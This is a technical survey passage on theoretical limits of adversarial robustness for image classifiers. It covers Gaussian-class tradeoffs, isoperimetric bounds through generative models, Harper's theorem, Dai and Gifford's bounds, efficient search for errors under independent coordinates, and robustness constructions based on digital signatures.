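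½(R₀ + B_ε) ≤ R_ε ≤ R₀ + B_ε.

The upper bound holds because an attack can succeed only if f is already wrong at x or assigns a different label to a nearby point. The factor ½ arises because an attacker always succeeds when both labels are within reach, but without an attack even the best classifier may be wrong at such an input up to half the time.

Zhang and colleagues also show that the extra error caused by an attack need not be proportional to ε. Suppose the more likely label switches back and forth many times over short distances. A classifier that follows every switch has a long decision boundary, and one that ignores the switches makes more ordinary errors. If the probability of each label changes at a bounded rate, ignoring a switch of width h adds about h² to the error, while following it adds about ε, so it is better to ignore switches narrower than about √ε. For one family of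 such distributions, the resulting extra error in the worst case is of order ε^(3/4), which for ε = 0.0001 is ten times ε, apart from constants. Knowing the distribution exactly would not reduce it. These rates hold for a fixed number of dimensions and do not show how the extra error grows with dimension.

In *Geometrically Constrained Learning I*, Lange, Marcussen and Vasilyan (2026) study a separate question, whether an algorithm can find a classifier with a short boundary when inputs are Gaussian. They consider all classifiers for which, for every r, at most a fraction Kr of inputs lies within distance r of the decision boundary. K is bounded by a fixed constant for balls, grows like √(log m) for intersections of m half-spaces, and can reach the order of d^(1/4) for convex sets in d dimensions.

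Earlier algorithms could nearly match the accuracy of the best classifier in this family, but the classifiers they returned could have much longer boundaries. Lange and colleagues search for a polynomial with an extra variable that represents the radius of the attack. A constraint on the polynomial's gradient ensures that its values at radius r and −r approximately bound its values at all points within r of the input. The resulting classifier's error rate is within τ of the best in the family, and the share of inputs within r of its boundary is at most a constant times Kr. For Gaussian inputs, a learner can therefore approach the best accuracy in the family while keeping the boundary almost as short. The result is theoretical for now because of the algorithm's running time. Even when Kr is no larger than about τ, the running time grows like d to the power of about K²/τ², up to constants and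 logarithmic factors in the exponent, and K²/τ² is already 100 for K = 1 and τ = 0.1.

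## How robust can a classifier be on Gaussian data and on images generated from Gaussian noise?

If each class has a Gaussian distribution, we can calculate the highest possible robustness exactly. Suppose two equally likely classes have centres m and −m, and each input x is the centre of its class plus Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ in every coordinate. The two distributions overlap, so no function of the input always gives the correct label. We therefore use the corrupted-input definition, taking the class that produced x as its true label.

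### Two Gaussian classes

Without an attack, the most accurate classifier picks the class with the nearer centre. Its decision boundary is a hyperplane at distance ‖m‖ from each centre. It errs when the noise in the direction of the boundary exceeds ‖m‖, which has probability Φ(−‖m‖/σ). An attacker with an ℓ2 budget of ε can move each input straight towards the boundary, so a noise of ‖m‖ − ε is then enough for an error:

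adversarial risk = Φ(−(‖m‖ − ε)/σ).

No classifier has a lower risk when ε < ‖m‖, because an attacker can ignore the classifier and move every input by ε in the direction from its own class's centre to the other's. The attacked inputs then follow two Gaussian distributions whose centres are each ‖m‖ − ε from the midpoint. Even the best classifier for these distributions errs with probability Φ(−(‖m‖ − ε)/σ).

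For ‖m‖ = 3σ, the risk is 0.13% without an attack, 2.3% at ε = σ and 16% at ε = 2σ. In 3,072 dimensions the noise is typically about 55σ long, so a perturbation of length 2σ, less than 4% of the noise's length, multiplies the risk by more than 100.

The result depends on how the attacker may change the input. Suppose ‖m‖ = 3σ comes from 10,000 coordinates, each with a mean of 0.03σ in one class and −0.03σ in the other. An ℓ∞ attacker who changes every coordinate by 0.03σ can make the two clouds coincide, which raises the risk of every classifier to 50%. If the whole difference is in a single coordinate, the same budget raises the risk only from 0.13% to 0.15%. *Provable tradeoffs in adversarially robust classification* (Dobriban, Hassani and colleagues, 2022) derives the best linear classifier against ℓ∞ attacks, which therefore ignores every coordinate whose mean is smaller than the budget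 ε.

### When one class is rarer

Earlier work had already settled the case of equally likely classes under ℓ2 attacks. Dobriban and colleagues extend it to classes of unequal size, where accuracy and robustness conflict. If the class at m makes up a share p < 1/2 of the inputs, the most accurate classifier moves its boundary from the midpoint towards m by

σ² ln((1 − p)/p) / (2‖m‖).

Under attack, ‖m‖ − ε replaces ‖m‖, so the boundary with the lowest adversarial risk lies closer to the rare class, or even beyond its centre. When p = 1/2, the logarithm is zero and the two boundaries are the same.

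One of their examples has ‖m‖ = σ = 1, p = 20% and ε = 0.5. Their formulas give the following values.

| Classifier | Distance of boundary from midpoint | Error without attack | Adversarial risk | Rare class mislabelled without attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Most accurate | 0.69 | 11.2% | 20.8% | 38% |
| Lowest adversarial risk | 1.39 | 13.7% | 18.6% | 65% |
| Always answers "common class" | none | 20% | 20% | 100% |

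Under adversarial attack, the most accurate classifier does worse than one that ignores the input. The most robust classifier reduces the risk by misclassifying most of the rare class.

Using a more complicated classifier does not remove this conflict. Dobriban and colleagues prove that for every classifier f there is a linear classifier that does at least as well both with and without the attack. In what follows, the class at m is positive and the other is negative, S₋ is the region where f predicts "negative", and S₊ is the region where it predicts "positive".

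1. Replace S₋ with a half-space H₋ on the negative side that has the same probability under the positive class. By the Gaussian isoperimetric theorem, its ε-neighbourhood is no more probable than that of S₋.
2. Replace S₊ in the same way with a half-space H₊ on the positive side, matching its probability under the negative class.
3. Check that H₋ and H₊ leave no gap. By the Neyman–Pearson lemma, a basic result on statistical tests, no set with the same probability as H₋ under the positive class is more probable than H₋ under the negative class. The probabilities of H₋ and H₊ under the negative class therefore add up to at least 1, so the two half-spaces together cover the space.

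Any boundary in the overlap of H₋ and H₊ gives a linear classifier that makes no more errors on either class than f does. Moving this boundary back and forth therefore produces every optimal combination of accuracy and robustness, and neither more data nor a larger network can improve on these combinations.

When a third Gaussian class lies between the other two, a classifier with two parallel boundaries can assign it the slab between those boundaries. If the slab is no wider than 2ε, an attacker can push every input out of it, so the slab doesn't help classify the middle class robustly and only lets the attacker cause more errors on the outer classes. Dobriban and colleagues show that the best classifier with parallel boundaries either makes the slab wider than 2ε or ignores the middle class entirely. A slight change in the class sizes can switch the best classifier from one to the other.

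For other distributions, accuracy and robustness can conflict even when the classes are equally large. *Theoretically Principled Trade-off between Robustness and Accuracy* (Zhang, Xing and colleagues, 2019) gives an example with inputs spread evenly over the interval from 0 to 1, where the correct label alternates between consecutive intervals of length ε. A perfect classifier has an adversarial risk of 100%, while one that always gives the same label is wrong half the time, with or without an attack.

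### Images as functions of Gaussian noise

A neural network can turn Gaussian noise into realistic images, even though photographs themselves are not Gaussian-distributed. Such a generator g maps a latent vector z, a list of d independent standard Gaussian numbers, to an image g(z). In *Adversarial vulnerability for any classifier*, Fawzi, Fawzi and Fawzi (2018) use the transfer principle for images of a Gaussian to prove an upper limit on the robustness of any classifier on the generated images.

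They require g to be smooth, in the sense that nearby latent vectors produce similar images. A modulus of continuity ω makes this precise:

‖g(z) − g(z′)‖ ≤ ω(‖z − z′‖) for all z and z′.

If g has Lipschitz constant L, we can take ω(t) = Lt. The definition also allows ω(0) > 0, so g may jump. In that case the theorem gives no information about perturbations smaller than ω(0).

Fawzi and colleagues use the prediction-change definition, which counts every change of label, including correct ones. The in-distribution robustness of an image is its distance to the nearest generated image that the classifier labels differently. Its unconstrained robustness is its distance to the nearest point, generated or not, that the classifier labels differently, so it is never larger than the in-distribution robustness.

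Suppose f gives label i to a share pᵢ of the generated images. Let aᵢ = Φ⁻¹(1 − pᵢ), and let s = ω⁻¹(ε) be the latent distance that corresponds to an image distance of ε. Their Theorem 1 states that the share of images with in-distribution robustness at most ε is at least

Σᵢ (Φ(aᵢ + s) − Φ(aᵢ)).

To prove this, we fix a label i and consider the set of latent vectors whose images have any other label. This set has measure 1 − pᵢ = Φ(aᵢ), so its s-neighbourhood has measure at least Φ(aᵢ + s). The latent vectors in the neighbourhood but outside the set therefore have measure at least Φ(aᵢ + s) − Φ(aᵢ). Each of them has label i and lies within s of a latent vector with another label, so the images of the two vectors are at most ω(s) = ε apart. Each latent vector has only one label, so we can add these measures over all labels.

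With two equally common labels, this is the earlier bound for decision boundaries in Gaussian space, 2Φ(s) − 1, with the latent distance s in place of ε. It is 68% for s = 1 and 95% for s = 2, whatever the number of pixels. If no label covers more than half of the images, the share is at least

1 − √(π/2) · exp(−s²/2).

For K equally common labels, with K at least 5, Fawzi and colleagues give a version that shows the effect of K:

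1 − √(π/2) · exp(−s²/2 − s√(ln(K²/(4π ln K)))).

The published equation has the image distance η in place of the second s. This is a misprint, since the lemma in the paper's appendix has the latent distance in both places. The printed formula would also give a different result if we measured brightness from 0 to 255 instead of 0 to 1, although the images would be the same.

More labels mean more boundaries, so the typical image lies closer to one. For ten equally common labels, a = Φ⁻¹(0.9) = 1.282. To find a latent distance s within which at least 25% of images change label, we solve 10(Φ(a + s) − 0.9) = 0.25. This gives Φ(a + s) = 0.925, so a + s = 1.440 and s = 0.158. The distance is 0.319 for two labels and about 0.084 for 1,000. A latent vector with d = 100 has a typical length of about 10, so the distance for ten labels is about 1.6% of that length.

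### Which classifiers attain the bound

A classifier with two equally common labels attains the bound if the boundary between them is a hyperplane through the origin of latent space and the inequality for ω is an equality. Moving a latent vector by s can then change its label exactly when the vector is less than s from the hyperplane, which has probability 2Φ(s) − 1. The generator can map this hyperplane to a complicated surface in image space, so the classifier need not be linear in the pixels.

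Fawzi and colleagues add that the bound is exact more generally when the classifier's regions are linearly separable in latent space. That cannot hold for three or more labels, because equality would require every label to occupy a half-space, and three half-spaces cannot divide a space without overlapping.

A complicated boundary in latent space can make a classifier far less robust than a flat one does. Fawzi and colleagues consider a checkerboard of unit cells that alternate between two labels. A latent vector is more than s from the other label only if it is more than s from every wall of its own cell, which becomes unlikely in high dimension. For s at most 1/2, at least a share 1 − (1 − s)^d of latent vectors in d dimensions lie within s of the other label. With d = 100 and s = 0.02, this lower bound is 87%, compared with a share of 1.6% for a hyperplane through the origin.

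### The 2018 experiments

Fawzi and colleagues compared their bound with the robustness of trained networks on two sets of small colour images, SVHN (house numbers) and CIFAR-10 (animals and vehicles), each with ten classes. For each set they trained a DCGAN, an early image generator, with d = 100. They used an attack algorithm to estimate how much generated images had to change before the networks labelled them differently.

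The table gives 25th percentiles, so a quarter of the images are at least this close to a change of label. Latent distances are fractions of the typical length of a latent vector, and image distances are fractions of the typical length of an image.

| Classifier | Error rate | Latent distance | In-distribution distance | Unconstrained distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **SVHN: upper bound** | | 0.016 | 0.36 | 0.36 |
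| LeNet, two layers | 11% | 0.0061 | 0.033 | 0.0039 |
| ResNet-18 | 4.8% | 0.0061 | 0.031 | 0.011 |
| ResNet-101 | 4.2% | 0.0066 | 0.031 | 0.014 |
| **CIFAR-10: upper bound** | | 0.016 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| VGG | 5.5% | 0.0025 | 0.0048 | 0.00023 |
| Wide ResNet | 3.9% | 0.0030 | 0.0059 | 0.00020 |
| Wide ResNet, adversarially trained | 16.0% | 0.0036 | 0.0083 | 0.0020 |

In latent space, the bound is about 2.5 times the measured distances on SVHN and 4 to 6 times those on CIFAR-10. For unconstrained attacks, it is 26 to 92 times the measured distances on SVHN and 50 to 500 times those on CIFAR-10. Adversarial training, which trains a network on attacked images, increased the unconstrained distance tenfold but left it at a fiftieth of the bound. The attack may not find the nearest point where the label changes, so the true gaps may be larger.

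The image-space bound is looser because it depends on ω as well as on the isoperimetric inequality. The modulus ω reflects the direction in latent space that changes the image most, but the nearest change of label may lie in a direction that changes the image much less. On SVHN, the upper bound on relative distance is about 22 times as large in image space as in latent space, but the measured in-distribution distances are only about 5 times the measured latent distances. On CIFAR-10, these ratios are about 6 and 2.

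Estimating ω introduces further error. Fawzi and colleagues drew 100 latent vectors and, for each, used gradient ascent to look for the neighbour within a given distance whose image differed most. They allowed a small share κ of latent vectors to exceed the estimated ω and subtracted κ from the probability in the theorem, so they needed a latent distance larger than 0.158 to guarantee that 25% of images change label. Gradient ascent can also miss the largest change, so 0.36 and 0.10 are estimates of the bound, not proven limits.

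### Attacks that leave the generated images

The unconstrained distances in the table are often much smaller than the in-distribution ones, by a factor of 8 for LeNet and 30 for the ordinary Wide ResNet. Fawzi and colleagues prove that any classifier f can be modified to reduce this factor to at most 2. The modified classifier replaces each input with the nearest generated image and returns the label that f gives to that image. It agrees with f on generated images, so its accuracy and in-distribution robustness stay the same.

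To prove the factor of 2, let x be a generated image, x′ an input to which the modified classifier gives a different label, and y the generated image nearest to x′. Since x is also a generated image, y is at least as close to x′ as x is. The distance from x to y is therefore at most twice the distance from x to x′. Since y has a different label from x, the distance from x to y is also at least the in-distribution robustness. The distance from x to x′ is then at least half of that robustness.

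Isoperimetry therefore does not explain why some networks are so much weaker against unconstrained attacks. A practical drawback of the remedy is that the modified classifier must search the generator's whole output for every input. The remedy helps with real photographs only if the generator can closely reproduce them.

### Perturbations that fool two classifiers

Attacks designed for one network often work on another. Fawzi and colleagues offer a partial explanation. Suppose that f and h disagree on at most a share δ of generated images, and that each label's share under f is at most 1/2 − δ. Then for at least a share

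1 − √(π/2) · exp(−s²/2) − 2δ

of images, a single perturbation of size at most ε changes the labels from both classifiers.

The proof applies the Gaussian theorem to the set of latent vectors that neither classifier labels i. This set has measure at least one half, so most latent vectors that both classifiers label i are close to it, and moving into it changes both labels. If two classifiers each err on 1% of images, they disagree on at most 2%, and with s = 3, at least 94% of images have a shared adversarial perturbation. The theorem shows that this perturbation exists, but not that an attacker who knows only f would find it, as happens when an attack transfers in practice.

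### Imperfect generators and human vision

In practice, a generator only approximates the distribution of photographs. Fawzi and colleagues allow for this with a coupling, which pairs each real image with a generated one. An attacker can move from a real image to its partner and, if the label has not changed, on to a generated image with a different label. If the average distance within pairs can be as small as δ, the average unconstrained robustness of real images is at most ω(0.47) + δ for ten equally common labels and a concave ω. The bound is useful only if δ is small compared with the perturbations of interest.

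The theorem also applies to people who classify images. To compare the size of perturbations with the size of images, Fawzi and colleagues scale the images to the typical length of a latent vector, about √d. If no label covers more than half of the images, a perturbation of size 2L changes the label of at least 83% of them. For L = 1, this perturbation is 20% of the typical image length when d = 100 and 2% when d = 10,000.

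They conclude that either small perturbations can change what people see in natural images, or no smooth generator with a high-dimensional latent space can describe those images. In the first case, people aren't necessarily making mistakes, because the perturbed image may really show something else.

The bounds for the generators of 2018, with d = 100, were still too large to force this choice. The theorem also bounds the length of perturbations, not how visible they are. Fawzi and colleagues left limits based on human perception as an open problem.

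### A separate generator for each class

Natural images might escape the dilemma if their classes do not blend smoothly into one another. A conditional generator allows for this by using a separate function gᵢ for each class i. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2020), in *Understanding the Intrinsic Robustness of Image Distributions using Conditional Generative Models*, derived and tested a limit for this case, using the error-region definition. If a classifier errs on at least a share α of every class, then

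adversarial risk ≥ Φ(Φ⁻¹(α) + ε/L) − δ.

L is an upper bound on how much any class generator stretches distances near a typical latent vector, and δ is the share of latent vectors where this bound may fail. The proof applies the Gaussian theorem within each class, so the result holds however far apart the classes are, as Dohmatob's limit does.

Separate generators also need to stretch distances less, because images of the same class are more alike. On MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, Zhang, Chen and colleagues estimated L at 27 for a single generator of all ten digits and between 8 and 10 for separate generators of the digits 0 to 4. They report that the limit of Fawzi and colleagues is vacuous for the single generator when ε is below 3. This can apply only to the simplified formulas, since the sum in Theorem 1 is positive for every s above zero. With ten equally common labels, L = 27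 and ε = 3, the theorem guarantees that at least about 18% of images lie within ε of a change of label.

They used three robust training methods to train classifiers on generated digits and on generated pictures from ten ImageNet classes, reduced to 32 by 32 pixels. They then measured the share of images that stayed correctly classified under attack. To calculate the limits, they set α to 1.5% for the digits and 15% for the ImageNet pictures, close to the error rates of the most accurate classifiers.

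| Generated images | ℓ2 size ε | Best measured robustness | Upper limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Digits | 1 | 94.8% | 98.2% |
| Digits | 2 | 83.5% | 97.8% |
| Digits | 3 | 58.9% | 97.2% |
| ImageNet classes | 1 | 68.5% | 83.5% |
| ImageNet classes | 2 | 49.1% | 81.8% |
| ImageNet classes | 3 | 27.8% | 80.0% |

The limits barely fall as ε grows, while the measured robustness collapses. Better estimates of L would probably widen this gap. The current estimates use 2,000 random neighbours of each latent vector, which can easily miss the direction of greatest stretching and so underestimate L. A larger L would make the limit even weaker.

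Zhang, Chen and colleagues also estimated the intrinsic robustness from below, because a loose upper limit does not prove that a better classifier exists. If we could correct all of a trained classifier's mistakes outside the set of generated images, its error rate on generated images would stay the same, and only attacks that end at another generated image could still succeed. In principle, then, some classifier with the same error rate has overall robustness equal to the original classifier's in-distribution robustness.

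Measured in-distribution robustness was much higher than unconstrained robustness and closer to the upper limit, especially for the ImageNet pictures. This suggests that most of the successful attacks ended outside the set of generated images, where the isoperimetric argument does not imply that a classifier must make mistakes. However, searching for adversarial examples among generated images is a hard optimisation problem, and if the search missed closer ones, the true in-distribution robustness is lower than estimated.

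## How many bits or pixels must change, and can an attacker find them?

If a classifier errs on 1% of all n-bit strings and n is large, at least half of all strings lie within 1.17√n bit flips of a misclassified string. For strings of 10,000 bits this is 117 flips, while two random strings differ in about 5,000 places. Diochnos and colleagues derived this limit by applying Harper's theorem to the set of misclassified strings.

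The table gives the number of flips that always suffice when the error rate is 1%, rounded up.

| Attacker's goal | Every n | Large n | n = 10,000, by the large-n formula |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raise the risk to 50% | 1.52√n | 1.17√n | 117 |
| Raise the risk to 99% | 3.04√n | 2.33√n | 233 |
| Reach an error from every input (average number of flips) | 1.53√n | 1.17√n | 117 |

The last row concerns the average distance from a random input to the nearest error. This average is the sum, over r = 0, 1, 2 and so on, of the share of inputs farther than r from the error region, and Harper's theorem bounds every term. If μ is the error rate, the result for large n is

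average distance ≤ −Φ⁻¹(μ)√n/2 + μ√(πn/8).

The published formula in Corollary 4.12 lacks the minus sign, so it gives a negative distance for μ = 1%. Its proof leads to the correct version.

A learned classifier's errors can lie much closer to typical inputs than the isoperimetric limit requires. In the earlier FIND-S experiment on 100-bit strings, with a true rule of 20 bits, the error rate was about one in a million and a typical input was about 10 flips from an error. For an error region of that size, Harper's theorem guarantees only that half of all inputs lie within 24 flips of an error. The errors were closer because they almost filled a subcube.

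Mahloujifar and colleagues extend the √n rate to any input made of n independent parts, such as an image with independent pixels. Here, one change can replace a whole part.

### All digital images of a given size

Dai and Gifford (2021), in *Image classifiers can not be made robust to small perturbations*, prove a limit that involves neither an error rate nor a ground truth. They consider all digital images of a given size and treat them as equally likely. An image consists of n channel values, three per pixel for a colour image, and each value has 2^b possible levels, where b is the bit depth. (Dai and Gifford use n for the side length of the image instead.)

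A class is the set of all images to which the classifier gives a particular label. Dai and Gifford call a class interesting if it contains at least one image and at most half of all images. At most one class can be larger than that, and it must contain a great many images that look like static. Their theorem states that, for every c > 0, in an interesting class

fewer than a share 2 exp(−2c²) of the images keep their label under every change of up to 2 + c√n channel values.

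A colour image of 224 by 224 pixels has n = 150,528 channel values. For a share of 1%, c = 1.63, and 2 + c√n is about 634. So in any class that fills at most half of the space, over 99% of the images can be moved to another class by changing at most about 634 channel values (0.4%). If the attacker may change all three values of a pixel, about 367 of the 50,176 pixels are enough.

The proof treats an image as a string of n letters from an alphabet of 2^b letters. These strings form a Hamming graph, in which two strings are neighbours if they differ in one letter.

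1. Let S be an interesting class, and let S′ be the images in S that keep their label under every change of up to k values. The k-neighbourhood of S′ lies inside S, so it fills at most half of the space.
2. By a version of Harper's theorem for larger alphabets, S′ grows at least as fast as some comparison set of the same size. A comparison set contains all strings with at most a given number of letters from a marked part of the alphabet, so its measure is the tail of a binomial distribution.
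3. Hoeffding's inequality shows that if such a set still fills at most half of the space after k steps, those steps have enlarged it by a factor of at least ½ exp(2(k − 1)²/n). For k = 2 + c√n this is more than ½ exp(2c²). (The paper prints the ½ as 2, but the theorem needs only ½.)
4. S is at least as large as the k-neighbourhood of S′, so S′ makes up less than 2 exp(−2c²) of S.

The bound holds for classes of any size, down to a single image. Smaller error regions are harder to reach because the attacker has to enter them. To change a label, the attacker only has to leave a class, and the proof gives its weakest result for classes that fill half of the space.

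### Bit depth and Euclidean distance

Each changed value contributes at most 1 to the squared ℓ2 distance, so 634 changes have an ℓ2 size of at most √634, or about 25.2. If the image has many brightness levels, an attacker can do better by changing many values slightly. Dai and Gifford show that fewer than a share 2 exp(−c²/2) of the images in an interesting class withstand every perturbation of ℓ2 size

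c + 2√n/2^b.

In the proof, each digital image corresponds to a small box in the solid cube [0,1]^n. The attacker moves from the image to a random point in its box, then to a nearby point in the box of a differently labelled image, and finally to that image. The isoperimetric inequality for the solid cube implies that the middle step has length at most c for most images. The first and last steps each have length at most √n/2^b, which shrinks as the bit depth b increases.

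The table combines both bounds for 224 by 224 colour images and gives an ℓ2 perturbation size large enough to change the labels of over 99% of the images in any interesting class.

| Bit depth | Levels per channel | Sufficient ℓ2 size |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 25.2 |
| 6 | 64 | 15.4 |
| 8 | 256 | 6.3 |
| 10 | 1,024 | 4.0 |
| 16 | 65,536 | 3.3 |

For comparison, two random 8-bit images of this size are about 159 apart. Dai and Gifford's constants are loose because they drop the factor √(2π) from the inequality for the solid cube. Keeping that factor and using exact values of Φ would lower the limiting size from 3.3 to about 1.03.

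### A classifier that comes close to the limit

A simple classifier shows that no general bound can be much smaller. It adds up all channel values and labels the image dark if the sum is below n/2, and bright otherwise. Changing one channel value alters the sum by at most 1, so a dark image whose sum is 100 below n/2 keeps its label after any 99 changes.

For random 8-bit colour images of 224 by 224 pixels, the sum has a standard deviation of about 112. Half of the dark images are therefore at least 76 below the threshold, and an attacker needs about 290 changes to relabel 99% of them. The general bound is 634. Both numbers grow like √n as images get larger, so they differ only by a constant factor. Dai and Gifford prove, without assuming that n is large, that at least a fraction 1 − 4c of the dark images withstand any c√n − 2 changes. For c = 1/8, this means that at least half withstand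 any 46 changes.

We can get closer to the bound by classifying images only by how many of their values are in the upper half of the range. This count has a standard deviation of √n/2, or 194, and one change alters it by at most 1, so an attacker needs about 500 changes to relabel 99% of the images with a low count. For large n, no class that fills half of the space can do better, because the comparison sets in Harper's theorem grow slowest when half of the alphabet is marked. Dai and Gifford's 634 is therefore only about a quarter too high.

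### Does the count cover photographs?

The 99% in the theorem is a share of all possible images in a class, and almost all possible images are noise. Neighbouring pixels of a photograph usually have similar brightness. In a random 8-bit image, only about 19% of neighbouring values differ by at most a tenth of the brightness range. If we divide the image's 150,528 values into 75,264 neighbouring pairs, the chance that at least half of the pairs are this similar is below one in 10^7,900. All the photographs in a class could therefore belong to the 1% that the theorem exempts.

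For example, the class "cat" could contain every image that differs from one photograph of a cat in at most 1,000 channel values. That photograph stays in the class after any 1,000 changes, well above 634. The theorem still holds, because the images with exactly 1,000 changes outnumber the rest of the class by about 38,000 to one, and one more change can take any of them out of the class.

The title of the 2021 paper is therefore stronger than its theorem. The theorem limits the robustness of whole classes but does not establish how robust a classifier can be on photographs. The abstract of Dai and Gifford's later version, *Fundamental limits on the robustness of image classifiers*, states that the class must take up at most half of the image space.

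Dai and Gifford argue that the limit applies to human vision too. They imagine a person who looks at images on a monitor and labels each one or leaves it unlabelled. A computer stores the answers so that a repeated image always gets the same one. If the person leaves at least half of all possible images unlabelled, as we would expect because most of them look like static, the labelled images form an interesting class. For over 99% of the labelled images, some change to at most 634 values must then remove the label.

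Dai and Gifford conclude that a very small perturbation can hold the meaning of most meaningful images. They compare such perturbations to line drawings, and show that a few lines in the shape of a parachute are recognisable on top of a photograph or static. On a 224 by 224 image, 367 pixels are enough to outline a square with sides of 92 pixels. In their view, a computer vision system that matches human vision should not be robust to such changes either. The comparison works less well for ℓ2 distance. A white outline of the square on black has an ℓ2 size of about 33, five times the 6.3 in the table, and Dai and Gifford have no similar explanation for perturbations as small as 6.3.

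The argument holds for the labelled images as a whole, but most of these are again borderline cases. If people can recognise a parachute in static, far more images contain a barely recognisable parachute than a clear one, and a few changes can hide the barely recognisable ones. A clear photograph of a parachute may be much farther from any unlabelled image. The changes can also be easy to see, since setting 634 values to black or white leaves visible specks. The theorem therefore does not explain the familiar failure in which a network changes its label while a person sees no difference.

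### From existence to an efficient search

Harper's theorem shows that an error is nearby but not how to find it. A string of 10,000 bits has about 10^275 strings within 117 flips, far too many to check.

Random guessing does not help an attacker much. Suppose the errors are the strings with at most 5,000 ones, and the input has 5,050. An attacker who flips 50 bits at random reaches an error only if all 50 were ones, which has probability about one in 10^15. An attacker who knows the rule can choose 50 ones to flip, but other error regions can have any shape, and the attacker may only be able to test whether a given string is an error.

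Mahloujifar and Mahmoody (2018), in *Can Adversarially Robust Learning Leverage Computational Hardness?*, showed that an attacker can search for errors efficiently when the input's coordinates are independent. If the error rate is a constant such as 1%, their attack finds an error by changing at most a constant times √n of the n coordinates. It runs in polynomial time, so its running time grows no faster than a fixed power of n. Mathematicians call this computational concentration of measure, because an algorithm finds the nearby point that ordinary concentration only proves to exist.

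The attack goes through the coordinates from first to last. At each step it estimates the chance of ending in the error region if the coordinates so far stay fixed and the rest are random. To do this, it completes the string at random many times and takes the fraction that are errors. The chance starts at the error rate μ and ends at 1 if the final string is in the error region, and at 0 otherwise.

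The 2018 attack replaces a coordinate with the best available value if doing so raises the chance of error by at least a threshold λ, or if keeping the current value would lower that chance by at least λ. The coordinates it leaves alone move the chance up and down at random, by about λ√n in total, and the number of replacements is of order 1/λ. For a constant error rate, choosing λ of order 1/√n keeps the random movement to a constant and the number of replacements to order √n.

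This method fails when errors are rare. To keep the random movements from bringing the chance of an error down to 0, λ has to be well below μ/√n. The bound on the number of replacements then exceeds √n/μ, which is more than n once μ is below 1/√n, or 1% for 10,000 bits.

*Computational Concentration of Measure* (Etesami, Mahloujifar and Mahmoody, 2019) solves this problem by comparing ratios instead of differences. Its attack replaces a coordinate if doing so would multiply the chance of an error by at least e^λ, or if keeping the present value would multiply it by e^(−λ) or less. If the chance starts above 0, it stays above 0, so an attack that uses exact probabilities always ends at an error.

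To bound the number of replacements, they follow the logarithm of the chance, which rises from ln μ to 0. On average, a step raises the logarithm by at least λ times the probability of a replacement, minus λ²/2. Adding this up over n steps gives

λ · (average number of replacements) − nλ²/2 ≤ ln(1/μ).

With the best choice of λ, the average number of changes is at most √(2n ln(1/μ)), which is 303 for μ = 1% and 10,000 bits. McDiarmid's inequality gives a bound of 152 for the average distance to an error, so the bound for the efficient search is larger only by a constant factor of two.

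A real attacker must estimate the chance from samples, which is impractical when the chance is extremely small. Etesami and colleagues therefore stop the attack if the chance falls too far below μ, and prove that this rarely happens. Their final theorem covers every distribution with n independent coordinates and every error region of measure μ. With probability at least 1 − δ, the algorithm finds an error by changing at most a constant times √(n ln(1/(μδ))) coordinates, in time polynomial in n/(μδ).

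An attacker needs a lot of information to find these changes. If a classifier errs on one input in a million, the attacker must test millions of random inputs to see even a few errors. Under the error-region definition, each test also requires the correct label. An attacker who only wants to change the prediction needs only to query the classifier.

Most of these tests are on strings far from the input under attack. Etesami and colleagues prove that an attacker who tests only strings within the permitted distance needs exponentially many tests for some error regions. The same is true of an attacker who fixes all the tests in advance instead of choosing each one based on earlier answers.

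The result extends to Gaussian inputs under ℓ1 distance because each coordinate can be represented with many bits. The attacker converts the Gaussian vector into bits, runs the search on the Hamming cube and converts the result back. This works because both conversions approximately preserve the distributions, the conversion back to a vector does not stretch distances much, and converting a vector to bits and back gives a vector close to the original.

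The search also applies to attacks on training data, because a training set of N independent examples is a string with N independent coordinates. Suppose a learning algorithm trained on 50,000 random examples mislabels a given input in 1% of training runs. By McDiarmid's inequality, an attacker who may replace up to 679 examples with other correctly labelled ones can raise this to 99%. Mahloujifar and colleagues proved that such replacements exist, and Etesami and colleagues showed how to find them efficiently if the attacker may replace more examples, by a constant factor. Their algorithm chooses each replacement without knowing the later examples, so the attacker can act while the data are still arriving.

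The main restriction is that the coordinates must be independent, whereas each pixel in a photograph depends strongly on its neighbours. Etesami and colleagues have a version for dependent coordinates, but it describes an attack on a random process while it runs. Each replacement influences how the later coordinates are drawn, so the final string need not be close to any string the attacker started from. The researchers say explicitly that their attacks do not rule out robust classifiers for images or speech.

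### Robustness that rests on computational hardness

For some dependent distributions, nearby errors exist but no efficient attacker can find them, assuming standard cryptography is secure. Garg, Jha and colleagues (2019) use digital signatures to construct tasks with this property in *Adversarially Robust Learning Could Leverage Computational Hardness*. A signature is a short string that only the holder of a secret key can efficiently produce for a given message, but that anyone with the matching public key can check.

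Garg and colleagues start from any classifier with a low error rate that an attacker can often fool by changing a few bits. They define a new task in which each input consists of the original input x, a signature of x and the public key that checks it, with a separate key pair for every input. An error-correcting code encodes the public key so that an attacker must change a constant fraction of the encoded bits to make it decode to a different key. The new classifier labels x as before if the signature is valid and otherwise rejects the input.

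An attacker who changes x needs a valid signature for the new version. There are two ways to get one:

- Forge a signature under the existing key. No polynomial-time attacker can do this with more than a negligible probability if the signature scheme is secure.
- Substitute a key whose secret counterpart the attacker knows. This requires far more bit changes than the attacker may make.

An efficient attacker therefore succeeds hardly more often than the original classifier errs without an attack. An attacker with unlimited computing time can change the same few bits of x as before and find a valid signature by trying all possibilities. The signature is very short compared with the input, so the total change stays small, and adversarial examples exist close to many inputs.

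This does not contradict the search by Etesami and colleagues, because the signature depends on x and so the coordinates are not independent. The construction also requires a classifier that can reject inputs, which may not be an option when reading traffic signs in a moving car. Garg and colleagues give a second construction for classifiers that must always answer. It repeats the signature so many times that an attacker cannot alter every copy. The risk is then almost zero against efficient attackers and about one half against computationally unlimited ones, but the method works only for a specially designed task.

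In both constructions, some other classifier might withstand even attackers with unlimited computing power. Garg and colleagues note that they cannot rule this out when the ground truth is robust, and they give human vision as the example for images. (Dai and Gifford's claim that people are not robust is about the set of all images, including static.) But Garg and colleagues can also start from a task for which no efficient learning algorithm finds a robust classifier. In the resulting task, unlimited attackers can fool every efficiently learned classifier, but at least one of these classifiers withstands efficient attackers.

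They also prove a converse. If efficient attackers do worse than unlimited ones against some classifier, and the inputs are easy to sample, then some problems in NP are hard on average. NP is the class of problems whose solutions are easy to check. Finding an adversarial example is in this class because a candidate can be checked by running the classifier on it and measuring its distance from the original input. If all NP problems were easy on typical instances, an efficient attacker could find adversarial examples almost whenever they exist.

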